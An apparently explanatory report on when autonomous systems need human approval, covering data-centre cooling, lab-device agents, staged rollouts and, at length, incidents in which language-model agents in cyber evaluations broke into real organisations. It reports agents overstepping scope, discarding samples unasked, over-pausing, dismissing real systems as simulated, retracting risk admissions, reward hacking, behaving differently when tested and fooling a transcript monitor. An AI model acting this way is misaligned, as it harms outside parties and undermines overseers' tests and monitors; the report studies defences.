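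Users also create their own exemptions when they get too many approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions allowed practically anything. A well-designed check may therefore replace a careless exemption rather than careful review.

### When Google's operators stopped confirming

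Google moved the cooling of its data centres from human confirmation to automatic control in about two years. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google introduced in 2016 to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to apply each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the resulting energy savings in the cooling systems at around 40 per cent.

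The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the load over more machines. But the developers, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*, said carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google gave the system direct control at several data centres. It receives new sensor data and predicts the effects of possible actions every five minutes, so a person approving each choice would have to do so up to 288 times a day. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* notes that a person can still take over if an action seems too risky.

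Instead of approving each action, the operators now write a list of safety constraints, and the software checks each action against it before sending the instruction. A control system at the data centre then checks the instruction against its own constraints. 9to5Google reports that the software also discards low-confidence actions. This arrangement suits cooling because somebody can usually correct a poor setting before the building overheats. The published savings show that people could work with the software's recommendations, but not how often confirming them prevented a mistake.

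### Laboratory devices under the Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robot arms and other devices through a common interface. Each device gets a driver, which is software that accepts simple commands such as "read temperature" or "set temperature". The driver also gives the agent a file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

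The limits protect a device even if the agent reasons badly, but a command can stay within every limit and still ruin an experiment. Anthropic's announcement doesn't set a general rule for when a person must approve an action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's understanding of physical processes still requires expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, for example, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in a sample were not software bugs. Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard open source.

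*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compares the first laboratories' different choices about whether an agent must ask before acting. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop it. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent decided that an experiment's results were too poor, threw away the plate of samples, halved the highest concentration and repeated the experiment without asking anyone. Little was lost because the samples contained a dye as a stand-in for a drug, but an agent should need a person's approval to throw away samples from a patient.

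At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent often paused for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra would still rather have an agent be too cautious than not cautious enough, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*. A laboratory could avoid many of these pauses by approving a procedure and a budget in advance. For example, it might let the agent use three plates and any concentration up to a stated maximum, but require it to ask before using a fourth.

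The Carnegie Mellon team also tested the system with six deliberate faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and it blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but a system that blocked only 61 per cent of such faults would still block all six about one time in 20. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't explain how the standard authenticates agents, assigns permissions or logs commands. Approval depends on all three, because a laboratory needs to know which agent requested an action, who was entitled to approve it and what the device then did.

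The announcement doesn't describe a simulated preview either. A laboratory that wants one would have to add it, as Wang and colleagues did for their equipment. Alternatively, it could let the agent practise on hardware that nobody depends on, as QuEra did.

### Releasing a policy in stages

A team can approve a whole policy instead of its individual actions and extend the policy's authority gradually. At first, the policy can run beside the existing controller without any power to act. It receives the same sensor data, and the software records what it would have done. If its choice matches the controller's in 960 of 1,000 decisions, engineers can examine the other 40 and preview both choices for each.

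This stage puts nothing at risk, but judging whether the policy's 40 choices would have worked still depends on the simulator. The policy also never has to recover from its own mistakes, because the controller keeps the system on its usual path.

Tests on practice hardware can supply some of the missing evidence. On a test rig worth about $0.7 million, QuEra's agent developed a program that restores a laser to its exact frequency after a disturbance. People set the safety limits and reviewed the agent's work. The finished program runs without a language model, and it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, according to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026). It checks the result against an independent measurement of the wavelength, and it did not report success in any of the five failed trials. QuEra plans to move the program to working machines.

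The first runs on the real system should be slow and cover a small area. *Do as I Do* (2026) checked the movements of two robot arms for collisions in a digital twin, then ran them on the real arms at about half speed. Halving the speed cuts an arm's kinetic energy to a quarter and gives an operator twice as long to react. It also makes some errors harder to find, because the force needed to accelerate the arm falls to a quarter and a motor too weak for the full-speed movement may pass the slow test. Operators should therefore raise the speed in steps and repeat the trials at each one.

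Before starting a stage, the team should decide what result would justify moving to the next. A failure rate of 1 per cent is still plausible after 300 runs without a failure, so that result may be enough to extend the working area but not to let people into it. Automatic approval can also be introduced in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic approval as a preview for one group of customers in March 2026. It became available to all users in July and the default for several subscription plans in August.

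The team should also be able to return to the previous policy at every stage. To do this, it should keep that policy with its settings, limits and simulator version, and practise switching back before an emergency. It should also decide in advance what triggers the switch, such as one contact with a person or three outcomes in a day that differ clearly from their previews. Switching back restores the old behaviour, but it can't repair a broken instrument or recover a used sample.

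### When an approval should expire

An approval is valid only for the conditions that the reviewer considered. Approval of a single movement among objects that people can shift may last only a few seconds, so the software should compare the scene with the preview again just before the arm starts. Approval of a whole policy can last for months, but it should lapse if someone changes the gripper, moves a camera or retrains the policy. Refitting the simulator should trigger new previews.

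Wang and colleagues' filter can accidentally keep an outdated approval in force. Once a program has passed, the filter stores a fingerprint of its text and lets identical copies skip the simulation. If operators later tighten a voltage limit, the approval stays valid even if the program now exceeds the new limit. The filter doesn't detect this, so an operator has to cancel the approval by hand. Approvals that people issue can also cover repeated use and carry over between sessions until somebody revokes them.

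The software could cancel every stored approval whenever a limit changes, but Wang and colleagues think simulating all the programs again during routine tuning would take too much work. Keeping the list of operations from each program's preview might reduce that work. After a change, the software could compare the stored values with the new limits and cancel only the approvals whose values fall outside them, as long as the program's inputs were still the same.

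## Agents that misjudge whether they are in a simulation

Wang and colleagues' agent has no direct connection to the laboratory equipment, so it can't damage anything while practising. In 2026, several language models without that protection entered the computer systems of real organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open.

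An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one may do damage that it treats as imaginary. An agent may also recognise a simulation and behave better there than it would elsewhere, which makes it look safer than it is. A robot policy that only turns a list of positions into movements is unlikely to do either. Language models could do both, because they are trained on text about simulations and tests and often write out reasoning about their situation before they act.

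### What Anthropic reported in July

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's machine. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models in these exercises had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

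Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates.

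Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model lost contact with its target, looked for it online and broke into another company's application. It stopped when it concluded that this company had nothing to do with the exercise.

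Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to these three incidents. It judged the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, which arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated. The total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, so the rate of about one in 23,500 isn't the chance that a model with an open connection will attack somebody.

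The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately switched internet access on, as it usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### The revised account

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also entered a machine belonging to an outside party. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

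Anthropic also withdrew its explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It concluded instead that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that a situation was simulated. It also found that the models were reckless, in that they tended to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each result from the incident without seeing the rest of the run. They judged 79 per cent of the results likely to have come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. Bias may not explain all of this difference, because the model in the incident had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, and someone who trusted those instructions would also have read the evidence differently.

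In a second, more convincing kind of test, Anthropic restarted the model from a recorded moment, changed what it saw and counted how often it carried on. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet the model acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of continuations, with or without that evidence. If it had proceeded because it believed it was in a simulation, doubt should have made it stop more often.

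The model changed its behaviour when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. In those continuations it never published the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

The revised account also makes the internal research model's decision to stop less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns.

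Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which was about permission, so better judgement about what is real would not have helped it. When asked at various points in the attack, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but treated outside machines as part of the exercise.

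### The replications

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare more models. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Another was a set of ordinary programming tasks that could be completed only by probing or breaking out of the test environment. The figures are the percentages of runs in which each model did so.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
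|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newer models that Anthropic emphasises, did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so the results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving at this task.

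The percentages do not estimate what the models would do on real systems. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's runs of this kind, the model believed everything was simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it believed the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors.

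Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and employees for an investigation. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and can be extended, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR publications do not contain these findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied only on Anthropic's risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's report of 5 November, which is about the use of AI in Anthropic's research, is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

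### Does practice without consequences teach carelessness?

A language-model agent may train on thousands of mock websites where deleting an account harms no one. If a reckless shortcut completes the task and the damage isn't penalized, reinforcement learning makes the shortcut more likely. The agent might then start real work still assuming that its surroundings are simulated and that damage doesn't matter.

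The incidents aren't a direct test of this hypothesis. They happened in evaluations, where the models were not learning, so any habit must have come from earlier training. Anthropic searched that training and found no single root cause.

In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes were tasks on mock websites and applications where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

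Other findings count against the hypothesis. If training had rewarded this excuse, it should have become more common, but in the relevant tasks its frequency fell from 0.65 per cent early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14 per cent late in training. The frequency late in Opus 5's training was higher, at 0.21 per cent, yet Opus 5 did far less harm in the replicated hacking exercise. The hypothesis could still be true, because training could have made the excuse rarer on mock websites without changing what the model does in unfamiliar situations. But these figures don't support a simple link between how often a model makes the excuse in training and how much harm it does later.

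The most informative comparison is between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with early exercises that teach a model when to give up and one trained without them. In these exercises, Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, but now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

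In a later experiment, Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and continued training it on a wider range of these exercises. A grading model scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the wider range. Because those exercises also had no real consequences, the result suggests that simulated practice can teach restraint if the reward favours it, and that the strong form of the hypothesis, that simulation itself causes carelessness, is probably wrong.

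Agents can also behave worse because of what their training rewards. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, or collecting reward by exploiting flaws in a task. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, this variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight ordinary models did. A tendency to complete tasks by any available means may therefore matter more than whether an agent believes it is in a simulation, though this evidence also comes from simulated tests.

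### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, as METR (2026) defines it, is an AI system's detection that it is in an evaluation. It does no harm if the system behaves the same way regardless. If behaviour changes, the test measures

h = r × h₁ + (1 − r) × h₂

where r is the share of tests that the agent recognises, h₁ is its rate of harmful acts in those tests and h₂ is its rate in the rest. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and never does harm in them, but does harm in 10 per cent of the tests that it takes for real work. The measured rate is 2 per cent. If the agent knows that it is doing real work once released, its actual rate could be 10 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

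In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Evidence from public use is valuable because it doesn't depend on a test the model might recognise, but it comes too late to prevent the first incident.

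Anthropic's September assessment measured parts of this problem. When the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. The difference is modest, but it means the model's answers depended partly on who it was told would see them.

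Anthropic also asked different models, just before key decisions in the recorded runs, whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5.1 correctly said they were real in about 65 per cent of its answers on the transcripts from Mythos 5 and about 79 per cent on those from the internal research model. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so in at most 22 per cent. A model that can tell real systems from simulated ones is less likely to attack a real company by mistake, but the same skill would help it notice a test and behave differently there.

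None of these figures measures how much better a model behaves because it has recognised a test. In the replicated hacking exercise, models did severe harm only when they thought the situation was at least partly fake, so a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be when it knows the effects are real. A team could measure the effect of recognising a test by giving the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing the rates of harm.

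### Why details give a simulation away

A simulator has to imitate every detail the agent might check. Simulated people often write like language models because language models write their messages. The internal research model judged that one reply came back too fast for a real connection, and it noticed that a well-known public file store was missing. If each of 20 details independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking wrong, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent.

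The same details can mislead an agent about a real system. The file store and the fast reply both came from the actual internet. The true date can also look suspicious, probably because a model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so a real date in 2026 may seem made up.

### More realism has a cost

Developers can remove the details that give a simulation away, but making simulations more realistic also makes real systems harder to recognise. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that 95 per cent of the environments an agent encounters are simulated, that every real system has a valid certificate, and that some simulations have one too.

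| Simulations with a valid certificate | Simulations that the agent can recognise by its absence | Chance that a system with a valid certificate is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the bottom row, the calculation is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.055

Good behaviour in crude simulations proves little, because the agent recognises nearly all of the tests. Realistic simulations make the tests more informative, but an agent that finds a valid certificate will then reasonably conclude that the system is probably simulated. Similarly, Anthropic noted in July that a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that a model has left an exercise, because good exercises contain realistic targets.

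A simulator updated from live sensors is especially hard for an agent to distinguish from the real world, because much of what the agent sees in it is current data from a real place. An agent controlling a robot arm may have no way to tell from the images whether its next command will move the simulated arm or the physical one.

A small chance that a system is real can still be a good reason to stop. Suppose solving an exercise earns 1 point and breaking into a real company loses 1,000. The attack is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below 0.1 per cent. Mythos 5 once put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, which would mean an expected loss of 50 points. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most, still far above the threshold. In all the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and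 the researchers asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

### Isolation, limits and cautious habits

The most dependable protection is a test environment in which the agent cannot reach anything outside, whatever it believes. Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Telling the agent that it has no internet access doesn't isolate it, and if the claim is false, it makes matters worse by giving the agent a reason to dismiss evidence to the contrary. Someone should therefore try every possible route out before the first run and after each change to the set-up.

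ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes Anthropic's new measures. Software blocks an agent that tries to leave its environment or reaches the internet, and alerts the people in charge. Outside testers must use hardened environments without internet access and check whether the tasks are possible. They must also let the model search for weaknesses under close supervision first, and monitor the tests continuously. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. These precautions make tests less realistic, but that is reasonable when the agent's purpose is to break into computers.

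A sensor-fed simulator can't be completely cut off from the real system, because it needs that system's data. But the connection can be one-way, as in a digital shadow. During training, the agent should have no passwords or keys that work on the real machine. Similarly, software agents that search a real catalogue but buy from a simulated copy should have search-only access to the real shop.

Stating explicitly what is in scope helps when isolation fails. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems the model could attack. When Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its attack, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of continuations. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years hardly changed this rate. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced it to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved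 reading data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

An instruction at the start of a long task may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder about scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed it. Software should therefore enforce the limits at every step, just as a plan has to pass checks before a real machine carries it out.

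Agents also need a way to end a broken task. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a penalty-free command for this, the model used it in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop and couldn't, so the team should test this command as carefully as it tests the isolation.

Any program that monitors the agent should judge its actions separately from its explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning described everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

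Finally, training can teach agents to act as if their effects might be real. One method is to reward agents for giving up on impossible tasks. A team can also deduct points for simulated damage according to how serious it would be in reality, just as the Belfast arm loses points for simulated collisions. A software agent can still make mistakes on a mock website while it learns, but it gains nothing by treating the damage as imaginary. The penalty should apply even when the agent correctly says that it is in a simulation. The instructions for a legitimate security exercise should name the systems that the agent may attack, so that caution doesn't lead it to refuse the task.
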